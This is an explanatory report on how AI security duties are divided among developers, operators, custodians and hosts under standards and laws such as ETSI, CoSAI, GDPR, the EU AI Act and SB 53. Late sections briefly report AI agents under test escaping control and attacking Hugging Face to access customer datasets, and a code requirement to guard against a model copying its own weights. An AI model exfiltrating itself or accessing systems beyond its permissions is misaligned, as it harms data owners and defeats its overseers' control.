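ETSI defines no role for the data owner, who is often not the custodian. Suppose a hospital stores its scans with an imaging company, whose administrators grant and withdraw access. The imaging company is a custodian, but it has no right to sell the scans to a model developer. The hospital may have the right to forbid the sale but no technical means of preventing it.

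ETSI's definition of a custodian blurs the distinction, because it includes both those who control permissions and integrity and those who set policies for how an AI system uses data. A publisher that licenses its archive "for search only, not for training" has set such a policy, though it may never have had access to the developer's servers. Read literally, the definition would make the publisher a custodian and require it to help secure assets it can't access. ETSI makes an exception for one duty, requiring parties to check and clean data only to the extent that they have access to it.

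The record of roles is clearer if it lists each dataset with two columns, one for the owner, who may make decisions about the data, and one for the custodian, who can enforce them. Where the names differ, the owner depends on the custodian to carry out its decisions.

CoSAI says it added an information layer to its framework to include data owners, but none of the framework's types of party is a data owner. The closest is the Data Provider, which could be a marketplace that has permission to pass data on but no say over what the original owner allows.

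### Three sets of names for the same parties

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It describes eight "personas", or types of party, that work in those layers. It reasons that companies organise themselves in many ways but the dependencies between the layers stay the same, so it is easier to place a component in a layer first and then ask who supplies it. The Cloud Security Alliance uses five roles, four for providers and one for customers.

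| What the party does | ETSI | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains or adapts a model | Developer | Model Provider | Model Provider | Whether adapting a model for one's own use counts |
| Builds an application on a model | Developer | Application Developer | Application Provider | ETSI doesn't separate this from making the model |
| Runs a model as a service for others | Operator, and developer if it also made the model | AI Model Serving | Orchestrated Service Provider | CoSAI separates this from supplying the platform |
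| Supplies software for building agents | Developer, if it creates an AI system | Agentic Platform and Framework Provider | Orchestrated Service Provider | Only CoSAI has a separate role |
| Supplies computing infrastructure | No role | AI Platform Provider | Cloud Service Provider | ETSI reaches hosts only through their customers' contracts |
| Supplies data | Data custodian, while it controls the data | Data Provider | No role | Whether data suppliers need a role of their own |
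| Adopts a system for its organisation | Operator | AI System Governance | AI Customer | CoSAI's persona sets rules, while ETSI's operator deploys the system |
| Uses the system | End-user | AI System User | AI Customer | The Alliance doesn't separate staff from their employer |
| Feels the effects without using it | Affected entity | No role | No role | Only ETSI includes these people |

"Developer" is the term in the table most likely to cause a serious misunderstanding. ETSI uses it for the laboratory that trained a model, the insurer that fine-tuned it and the software company that wrote an application for it. Zhou and colleagues use it only for the party that builds an application on a hosted model, and call the company that owns or licenses the model the "provider". If two companies sign a contract that gives a duty to "the developer", each could believe that the other has accepted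 it. A contract should name the company and the asset as well as the role.

Overall, the frameworks cover data suppliers least well. The AI Controls Matrix has no set of controls for the role of Mercor, the training data company that suffered the breach described earlier. In CoSAI's framework, Mercor would be a Data Provider, responsible for quality, provenance, privacy and classification. But CoSAI's most detailed tables for dividing tasks among parties have only five columns, and none is for Data Providers, so anyone using the tables for a data supplier has to add one.

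### How control moves with the delivery form

A company can control almost nothing about a model or almost everything, depending on how it gets the model. It can use a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, or build its own applications on models offered by a managed platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock. It can also rent only the machines, storage and networks, or download a model's weights and run them on machines it owns.

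The next table follows the detailed descriptions in CoSAI's appendix for the first three forms. "Supplier" means the company selling the application or platform, and "guardrails" means limits on what a model may output or do.

| Asset or decision | Finished application | Managed platform | Rented infrastructure | Downloaded weights on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and system prompt | Supplier | Customer | Customer | Customer |
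| Retrieved documents | Supplier | Shared | Customer | Customer |
| Choice of model | Supplier, sometimes customer | Customer, from a catalogue | Customer | Customer |
| Software that runs the model | Supplier | Supplier | Customer | Customer |
| Guardrails | Supplier | Both | Customer | Customer |
| Machines | Supplier or its host | Supplier or its host | Host | Customer |

The customer remains responsible for what users type in all of CoSAI's forms. A customer's security staff face the biggest change with rented infrastructure, where they take over the software that runs the model. Few will have done that before, and the host has no reason to check whether they do it well.

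CoSAI's summary table contradicts itself on rented infrastructure. It marks all five layers as owned by the customer, which its legend defines as the provider offering no default controls, but also as managed by the provider, which means the provider owns and operates them. Anyone adopting the framework should work from the appendix instead.

CoSAI also contradicts itself in the appendix. It makes the model provider accountable for built-in safety prompts even on rented infrastructure, but it also says that customers who rent infrastructure must implement all guardrails themselves. For downloaded weights, it is safer to assume that the customer is responsible, because whoever runs the model can delete a prompt that came with it.

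The last two columns also overlap in practice, because an organisation can download a model and run it on rented servers. An insurer that does this with Apertus should use the final column for everything except the machines.

Zhou and colleagues describe another arrangement, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which a closed model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The customer may then hold the machines that store the developer's secret weights, which makes it the developer's host as well as its client. Carelessness by either company can harm the other, so the record of roles needs an entry for each company's responsibilities to the other.

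### Resellers and models that nobody can recall

The UK government thinks its code is unlikely to cover vendors that sell models or components without helping to develop or deploy them, and refers these vendors to its codes on software and governance. That is reasonable for a reseller that passes on a licence and never touches the customer's data.

A gateway is a service that relays requests between customers and model providers. It can read every prompt and answer, keep logs, and send a request to a cheaper model than the customer chose. Whatever it calls itself, it is a custodian of the inputs while it holds them, and it operates part of the service. The customer can't easily detect a switch of models, so the customer's record should name both the gateway and the company the gateway claims to buy from, and mark that company as unconfirmed until there is evidence.

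Everybody knows who developed an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but the developer has no control over it after release. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in 2024. Of 31 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests), 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Meta couldn't have corrected those endpoints even if it had known about them, because they ran on other companies' machines.

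ETSI concedes that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. The requirement to provide security updates is one example. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't install that version for users or notify people who downloaded the weights anonymously. The developer can still be held responsible for its work before release, such as testing the model and publishing documentation and hashes, and the record should list it for that work only. Whoever holds a downloaded copy controls it and has any duty that depends on that control.

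A company that serves an unmodified open model to paying customers is clearly an operator, but it is less clear whether it is also a developer. This matters because ETSI requires developers that offer an API to protect it against attacks, for example by limiting how fast customers can send requests. The company hasn't adapted the model, but it has arguably created an AI system by putting the model behind an interface. It should accept the duty, since nobody else can limit its customers' requests.

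### A bank that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a bank downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on past transactions to detect fraud, and runs it on rented machines for its own staff. Under the European standard, the bank is both developer and operator. AI News gives a nearly identical example. The bank is also a custodian of the transaction records.

ETSI requires the bank, as a developer, to keep non-public training data inside its training and development environments, keep an audit trail of its models and datasets, and test the modified model before releasing it to staff. The bank must also repeat evaluations of the original model instead of relying on published scores. The original developer remains the developer of the base weights, so the record should have two entries under that role, one for the weights as published and one for the bank's changes.

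The other two frameworks are harder to apply. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a Model Provider develops, trains "and distributes" foundational or fine-tuned models on which others build. The bank distributes no models, so on a strict reading it is an Application Provider if it built the fraud-detection tool, and otherwise perhaps only an AI Customer.

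The difference affects who inspects the model. Providers are supposed to have independent assessments at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) instead asks customers to review their providers' assessments. If the bank classes itself as a customer, it will find no assessment of its fine-tuned weights, because no provider has seen them. It should use the Model Provider controls for those weights despite the wording, and the Application Provider controls for the tool around them.

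CoSAI's fine-tuning row makes the application developer responsible for the work and the model provider accountable for it. This suits a managed platform, where the provider runs the fine-tuning job and can refuse it. It makes no sense for a downloaded model, because the original developer doesn't know that the bank exists. Counting the bank as a Model Provider too would avoid this problem, and CoSAI's definition does include those who tune models for a particular domain. But the definition also mentions significant changes made "for distribution", so it is unclear whether the bank qualifies.

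Under all three frameworks, it is sensible to treat the bank as the developer of whatever it changed. If the bank later sells the model or gives it to a subsidiary, that role is no longer in doubt, because the bank is then distributing a model. Separate tests determine whether fine-tuning also changes the bank's legal status.

### A firm whose model reads another company's documents

Suppose an aircraft maintenance firm builds an assistant that answers mechanics' questions by searching an engine maker's manuals. The firm is both developer and operator, because it created the system and deploys it. The engine maker owns the manuals. Who the custodian is depends on where the text is.

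If the firm has copied the manuals into its own retrieval store, it controls who can open or alter the copy, so it is the copy's custodian. The engine maker remains custodian of the originals. When the engine maker corrects a manual, the mechanics keep getting the old instruction until the firm updates its store, so the record should name the person who makes these updates.

If the assistant searches the engine maker's server each time it gets a question, the engine maker stays in charge of the manuals and can cut off access at any time. The firm is still the custodian of the passages that end up in its prompts and logs. If the firm uses a hosted model, the provider also receives those passages, perhaps without the engine maker's agreement.

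CoSAI assigns responsibility for retrieved documents according to how the system is delivered. The customer is responsible on rented infrastructure, and the application's developer is responsible for a finished application. On a managed platform responsibility is "shared", and a firm using one has to work out for itself what that means. CoSAI doesn't list the documents' owner in any of the three cases, although the owner wrote the text and may be the only party able to tell whether a passage is correct.

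ETSI leaves a gap here too, because its only provision specific to custodians covers data a system was "trained on", and this model was never trained on the manuals. Nobody therefore has the specific duty to decide whether the assistant is a suitable use of the manuals. The firm and the engine maker have to settle that in their licence. This is easier than it would be for training data, because the firm can still delete the manuals from the store if the use is found unsuitable.

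The engine maker may not know about the assistant, for example if the manuals are on a public website. ETSI's definition could still make the engine maker a custodian, since it allows for data from public sources. But being named in someone else's record can't bind a company that never agreed to it. The firm should name itself as responsible for every duty that matters, and treat the website's text as untrusted, because anyone with access to the site could change it.

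## Duties that the law assigns

Under ETSI's standard, the bank that fine-tuned an open model is a developer, but a court won't start from that classification because each statute defines its own roles.

The party that a statute names can use a contract to delegate the work and recover losses, but it remains accountable for the work. For example, a bank can pay a host to encrypt its disks, and the host can promise to cover the bank's losses if it fails to do so. A regulator can still fine the party that the statute names, and an injured customer can still sue it.

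### Controllers and processors of personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about identifiable people, so it does not cover the engine maker's manuals. Their protection depends on the licence and on copyright and trade secret law.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The regulation has no role called data owner. The insurer is the controller of its claims letters. A host that stores them is a processor, because storage counts as processing. A model provider is also a processor if it uses the insurer's prompts only to answer them.

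If the provider uses those prompts to train its next model, it has chosen a purpose of its own. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding purposes and means becomes a controller for that processing, even if a clause describes it as "a processor at all times".

Two companies can also be joint controllers, for example when two insurers pool their claims records to train a shared fraud model and decide together what it is for and how to build it. Article 26 requires them to agree who will do what, and to make the essence of the agreement available to the people in the records. A claimant can still exercise her rights against either insurer, even if the agreement sends all deletion requests to one of them.

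Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Where appropriate, this includes encryption, regular testing, the ability to restore data after an incident, and the continuing confidentiality, integrity and availability of the systems that process the data. The article binds controllers and processors directly, so a host with inadequate security breaks the law even if the insurer agreed to it.

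The two must also have a written contract. ISW Legal's *Article 28* lists some of the subjects the contract must cover, including the controller's instructions, confidentiality, security and the use of further processors. The processor must also allow audits, help the controller respond to breaches, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) supplies standard clauses that companies can adopt. If a model provider rents machines from a host and the host fails in its data protection duties, the provider remains fully liable to the insurer for that failure.

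The deletion rule works well for files but badly for models, because a provider that fine-tuned a model for the insurer could return every claims letter and still keep weights that can reproduce some of them. The contract should therefore state that the provider must delete or return the weights and any checkpoints.

### Breaches and compensation

A personal data breach includes the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of data, as well as unauthorised access to it. An attacker who corrupts the insurer's claims records may therefore cause a reportable breach without reading any of them.

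Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The insurer can pay its host to prepare the notice, but the insurer is still responsible if the notice is late.

The 72-hour deadline may change. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions that the Commission published a second omnibus (a law that amends several others at once), on cybersecurity and data, alongside its proposal on AI. Under the November 2025 version, controllers would have 96 hours and would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. Contracts should refer to the statutory deadline instead of fixing it at 72 hours.

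Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people harmed by an infringement can claim compensation from a controller or processor. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the regulation gives specifically to processors, or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. Either party escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

If the host and the insurer are both responsible for harm from the same processing, each is liable to the victims for all of it. Suppose claimants lose €1 million, and a court finds the host 70 per cent responsible and the insurer 30 per cent. The claimants can collect the full amount from the insurer, which can then recover €700,000 from the host. If the host is bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss. A contractual cap on the host's liability may reduce what the insurer recovers, but it doesn't affect the claimants.

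### When the model itself is personal data

These duties apply to the theft of a weights file only if the weights contain personal data. European regulators have disagreed about whether they can. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, because they hold only numerical relationships between tokens.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different view in December 2024. It concluded in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators should assess each claim of anonymity individually.

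Under the test, it must be very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about people in the training set, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model. *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* describes the required likelihood as "low", but the opinion itself uses the stricter word "insignificant". Regulators must consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

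The developer has to supply evidence that it took effective measures. This evidence can cover how it selected and cleaned the data, which training methods it used to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documents don't show that the measures were effective, a regulator can find that the developer failed to meet its accountability duty under the GDPR.

The insurer's fine-tuned weights would probably fail the test, because models memorise small, repetitive datasets most. The developers of Apertus have a better case, because they used a training method that suppresses verbatim recall. But anybody can download Apertus and attack it for as long as they like, so its developers need stronger evidence than a company whose model is available only to its own staff.

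If a trained model contains personal data, everyone who stores a copy is processing that data. A partner that receives an insurer's fine-tuned weights then needs a legal basis for holding them and must secure them under Article 32 of the GDPR.

### What unlawful training means for a later deployer

A developer may have had no legal right to use some of its training data. According to the EDPB's opinion, the consequences for companies that later deploy the model depend on whether the model still contains personal data.

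Where it does, a separate company deploying the model has to make its own assessment. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, the company should check where the data came from and whether anyone has found an infringement in the model's development. The assessment should be as detailed as the risks of the deployment require. An insurer that uses a model to handle medical claims should therefore assess it in more detail than one that uses it to draft job advertisements.

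A developer's warranty that it trained the model lawfully is useful evidence, but the deployer still has to assess whether it did. If the same company trained the model without a legal basis and then deploys it, regulators look at whether training and deployment had separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis affects the later use.

According to A&O Shearman, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then truly anonymises it, the earlier infringement should not make later use of the model unlawful. If the deployer puts new personal data into prompts, the GDPR still applies to that data.

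Regulators can impose fines, restrict processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. The opinion also allows for erasure of the model itself. It doesn't bind companies, but national regulators are likely to follow it. An operator can therefore lose a model because of something its developer did years earlier. An indemnity might pay for a replacement, but it wouldn't keep the claims department working in the meantime.

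### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 protects systems whether or not they contain personal data. Its main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activities.

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it calls high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance, as well as certain safety components of products such as lifts. A model that prices the insurer's health policies is therefore high-risk. The bank's fraud detector isn't high-risk under the entry on credit scoring, which expressly excludes fraud detection.

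Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address:

- data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model fail
- attacks on confidentiality

The provider must ensure compliance, even if a component it bought is poisoned. The deployer has narrower duties, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system, and keeping the logs under its control for at least six months.

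None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

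The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones both the security requirements and the section that contains Article 25, which governs modifiers and suppliers. Until that section applies, companies that want the duties in Article 25 have to put them in their contracts.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying more units afterwards, as long as it doesn't materially change the design. A customer that buys such a system in 2028 therefore can't assume that it meets Article 15.

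A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets certain conditions. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the rule avoids duplicate assessments without lowering the standard. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the omnibus added a matching paragraph to the AI Act.

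### Changing a system can make a company its provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also takes on these duties if it makes a system high-risk by giving it a new purpose. For example, the insurer might buy a general assistant to draft letters and later use it to price health policies.

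Article 25 allows the companies to allocate the duties differently by contract in the case of rebranding, but not when a company modifies a system or changes its purpose. The insurer will therefore still be the provider of its pricing tool even if it hires the original supplier to do all the security work.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help its successor. In the omnibus, the European Union spelled out what this can involve:

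- documentation detailed enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurer should therefore read the supplier's terms before changing the assistant's purpose. Otherwise it could take on the duty to protect the system against poisoning without any right to learn how the supplier trained it.

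Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must also specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The omnibus added AI models to the list of parts by name. Suppliers of free, open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

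That creates a practical problem for the developers of Apertus, who don't know who has downloaded it. On its face, the provision would require a written agreement between them and any company that builds the model into a high-risk system. A public licence might be enough if it covered the necessary help, but most open licences include no commitment to provide any.

### Securing the weights of the largest models

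Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A provider that trains on rented machines can buy physical security from its host, but must still ensure that the protection is adequate.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the threshold, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

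These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the omnibus didn't delay them. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow the code has to show compliance in another way. A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, who must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others it expects.

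A signatory should keep a register of every device and location that holds the model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit who can access them. It should also guard against the model copying its own weights elsewhere. If somebody steals the weights in a serious breach, the signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days.

These security commitments end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download, because stealing it would add little to the danger. Its owner and customers might still lose a great deal from the theft, so they need a contract to cover commercial secrets.

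A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become its provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold for this of one third of the compute used to train the original model. For Apertus, one third is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the insurer fine-tuned all 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of claims letters, it would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

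If a company modifies a model and neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold takes on the Article 55 duties for its version.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's safety training, and the company that did it would remain far below the threshold. The threshold also does not apply under Article 25, so the insurer could be the provider of a high-risk pricing system without being the provider of the model inside it.

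### Securing weights in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

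The law sets no minimum level of security. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework, so a developer takes less legal risk by promising less in it. A developer must report theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and it then has 15 days to do so.

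New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, including on unreleased weights, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Both laws bind only the developer. A host that stores a frontier developer's unreleased weights has no duty under either law to secure them, so the developer has to bind the host to its own commitments by contract. Neither law requires a developer to protect its customers' prompts or fine-tuning data, though other privacy and security laws may cover them.

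### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on promises from AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies later accepted the deadlines given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no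 deadline for finishing their work.

The reported terms don't clearly require the January standards to cover the security of weights or customer data. The controls concern a model's capabilities and alignment, and cybersecurity appears among the dangers a model could create. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise protects other companies from the developer's model but doesn't cover theft of the model itself.

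A company could reasonably include theft in its standards, since its internal controls don't work on a stolen copy. Customers should ask to see the standards before relying on them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a customer that wants a right to see the auditor's findings needs a contract that grants it.

### California's case against OpenAI

A public promise about safety can have legal consequences if it proves misleading. That argument is part of California's case against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The case follows the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

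California has sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

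*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Foreseeability matters because courts are generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for unforeseeable harm to strangers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also points to reports it has published and safeguards it has strengthened since July.

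The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could instead count violations by the number of people misled, which would produce a much larger sum.

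Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The remedies Xinhua lists don't include damages for the owners of those datasets, who would need to bring their own claims. If California wins, developers could owe a duty to people with whom they have no contract, and they couldn't remove that duty through terms of service those people never accepted. This claim is untested, so it isn't yet a settled legal basis for dividing duties.

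### China's standard for generative AI services

China's GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, covering their training data, models and protective measures. Service providers are mainly responsible for meeting them. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but regulators can use it when they review a service. A Chinese provider that uses a foreign developer's model is likely to ask the developer for evidence about the training data.

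### Which duties a company can delegate

The table shows the legal position in December 2026. "Work only" means that another company can do the task, but the party in the middle column remains responsible for it.

| Duty | Party bound | Can it delegate the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure personal data (GDPR, Article 32) | Controller and processor, each for its own processing | Work only |
| Have a written processing contract (Article 28) | Controller and processor | No |
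| Notify the regulator of a breach (Article 33) | Controller | Work only |
| Tell the controller about a breach (Article 33) | Processor | Work only |
| Compensate people harmed (Article 82) | Any controller or processor responsible for the harm | No, but it can recover the others' shares |
| Assess whether a model containing personal data was lawfully trained | Controller that deploys it | Work only |
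| Secure a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Provider | Work only |
| Meet the provider's duties after rebranding a high-risk system (Article 25, same dates) | Company whose name is on it | Yes, by contract |
| Meet the provider's duties after a substantial modification or a high-risk change of purpose (Article 25, same dates) | Company that made the change | Work only |
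| Agree in writing on help for a high-risk system (Article 25, same dates) | Provider and its suppliers | No |
| Secure a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Model provider, including a modifier above the compute threshold | Work only |
| Publish and follow a framework for securing unreleased weights (SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Work only |
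| Adopt internal control standards (White House accord) | The six companies, voluntarily | No legal duty to delegate |
| Prevent models from harming third parties (California's suit) | OpenAI, if the state wins | Undecided |
| Meet basic security requirements (GB/T 45654-2025) | Provider of the generative AI service | Work only, where regulators apply the standard |

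## Choosing who should carry the remaining duties

The law leaves the parties to divide many duties between themselves. For example, Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the insurer and its model provider to secure the claims letters they process, but it doesn't specify which of them should test the claims assistant for prompt injection. They have to negotiate that, and each would probably prefer the other to do it.

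### Five tests for placing a duty

Five questions help to decide where a duty belongs:

- Who controls the asset?
- Who knows about the risk?
- Who can reduce the risk most cheaply?
- Who bears the loss if something goes wrong?
- Who can check the work?

Sometimes one party meets nearly all the tests. The insurer decides which tools its assistant can use, knows what they do, can switch one off in minutes, and is harmed if the assistant misuses one. In other cases, different parties meet different tests.

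| Duty | Control | Knowledge | Lowest cost | Loss | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep poisoned pages out of pretraining data | Developer | Developer, in part | Developer | Operators and their customers | Anyone with the provenance records, in part |
| Replace an outdated engine manual in a maintenance firm's retrieval store | Maintenance firm | Engine maker | Maintenance firm | Maintenance firm and airlines | Engine maker, if it has access |
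| Keep customers' prompts apart on a shared service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customers | Provider or an auditor |
| Protect fine-tuned weights that the insurer has passed to a partner | Partner | Insurer, which knows what the letters contain | Partner | Claimants and insurer | Partner, or an auditor it admits |
| Make a model resist prompt injection | Developer | Developer for the model, operator for its use | Disputed | Operator and its customers | Both, by testing |

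Control should count most because it is the hardest to transfer. The engine maker can't replace a file on the maintenance firm's server, even if it knows the file is wrong. Knowledge is easier to transfer, since the engine maker can send a notice whenever it corrects a manual. An indemnity can shift a loss to another party, and a right to audit lets an outsider check the work.

An organisation that hands a security duty to another party can still be harmed if that party fails. An earlier version of the AI Exchange, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, makes this point about companies that use models they didn't train. The model's maker is responsible for protecting the training process and may be blamed if training data leaks, but the company using the model still suffers if someone has manipulated the model's behaviour. OWASP therefore tells organisations to get assurance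 that other parties are handling the threats assigned to them.

### When one party can rely on another's work

The cost test is harder to apply than it looks, because a party that could do the work cheaply may have little reason to do it. The economist Hal Varian analysed this problem for computer systems in general. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats reliability as a public good, which means that everyone who depends on a system benefits from work on it, whoever paid. Each party is therefore tempted to free ride, or leave the work to the others. The result depends on how their efforts combine, and Varian distinguishes three cases:

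- **Total effort:** Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If a developer and an operator both test a model for flaws, an hour of testing by either of them helps.
- **Weakest link:** Reliability depends on the smallest effort. If both hold a copy of the secret weights, a thief will go for the copy with worse protection.
- **Best shot:** Reliability depends on the largest effort. If both keep backups of a dataset, one intact copy is enough to restore it.

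Suppose the chance that a system is safe is P = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the total effort the developer and operator put into testing. Each extra unit of effort then helps less than the one before. A safe system is worth €2 million to the developer and €8 million to the operator. A unit of effort costs the developer €1 million and the operator, which knows the model less well, €2 million.

Extra effort raises P at a rate of e^(−X). A company will keep adding effort as long as this rate, multiplied by the value it places on safety, is higher than its cost per unit of effort.

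- The developer on its own would stop when 2e^(−X) = 1. That gives X = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and P = 0.50.
- The operator on its own would stop when 8e^(−X) = 2. That gives X = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and P = 0.75.
- If they acted as one company, they would count both values and use the cheaper worker, stopping when 10e^(−X) = 1. That gives X = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and P = 0.90.

If each company decides for itself how much to test, only the operator does any testing, because by the time it stops, more testing isn't worth the developer's money. As a result, the system is less safe than it should be, and the company with the higher costs does all the testing.

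The developer wouldn't volunteer for the joint optimum, because it would spend 2.30 for an expected benefit of 1.80, a loss of 0.50, when it could gain 1.50 by doing nothing. But the operator's gain would rise from 3.23 to 7.20. The operator could therefore pay the developer anything between about 2.00 and 3.97 for the extra testing, and both would be better off.

The same values and costs give different results in the other two cases.

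| Case | Each company decides for itself | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Operator works, P = 0.75 | Developer works, P = 0.90 |
| Weakest link | Both work, P = 0.50 at best | Both work, P = 0.70 |
| Best shot | Operator works, P = 0.75, or developer works, P = 0.50 | Developer works, P = 0.90 |

In the weakest-link case, the company that cares less relative to its costs sets the level of protection for both, since guarding one copy of the weights better than the other achieves nothing. The optimum is lower than for total effort because both companies must pay for every improvement. With these numbers, best shot has a second stable outcome, although Varian treats it as equivalent to total effort. If the operator believes that the developer already keeps a mediocre backup, making a better one isn't worth the operator's money.

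Varian finds that when companies' costs differ, adding more companies makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A developer that shares secret weights with a fifth host, for example, adds one more company that might be careless.

### Penalties, and who commits first

For total effort, Varian recommends that the party with the lowest costs pay a fine equal to the others' losses whenever the system fails. A developer that faces a fine of 8 has 10 at stake in total, so it chooses the joint optimum. The fine can go to the operator as compensation. The operator then has no reason to test, but at the optimum it wouldn't test anyway. Compensation larger than the loss would be a mistake, because a customer might then want the system to fail.

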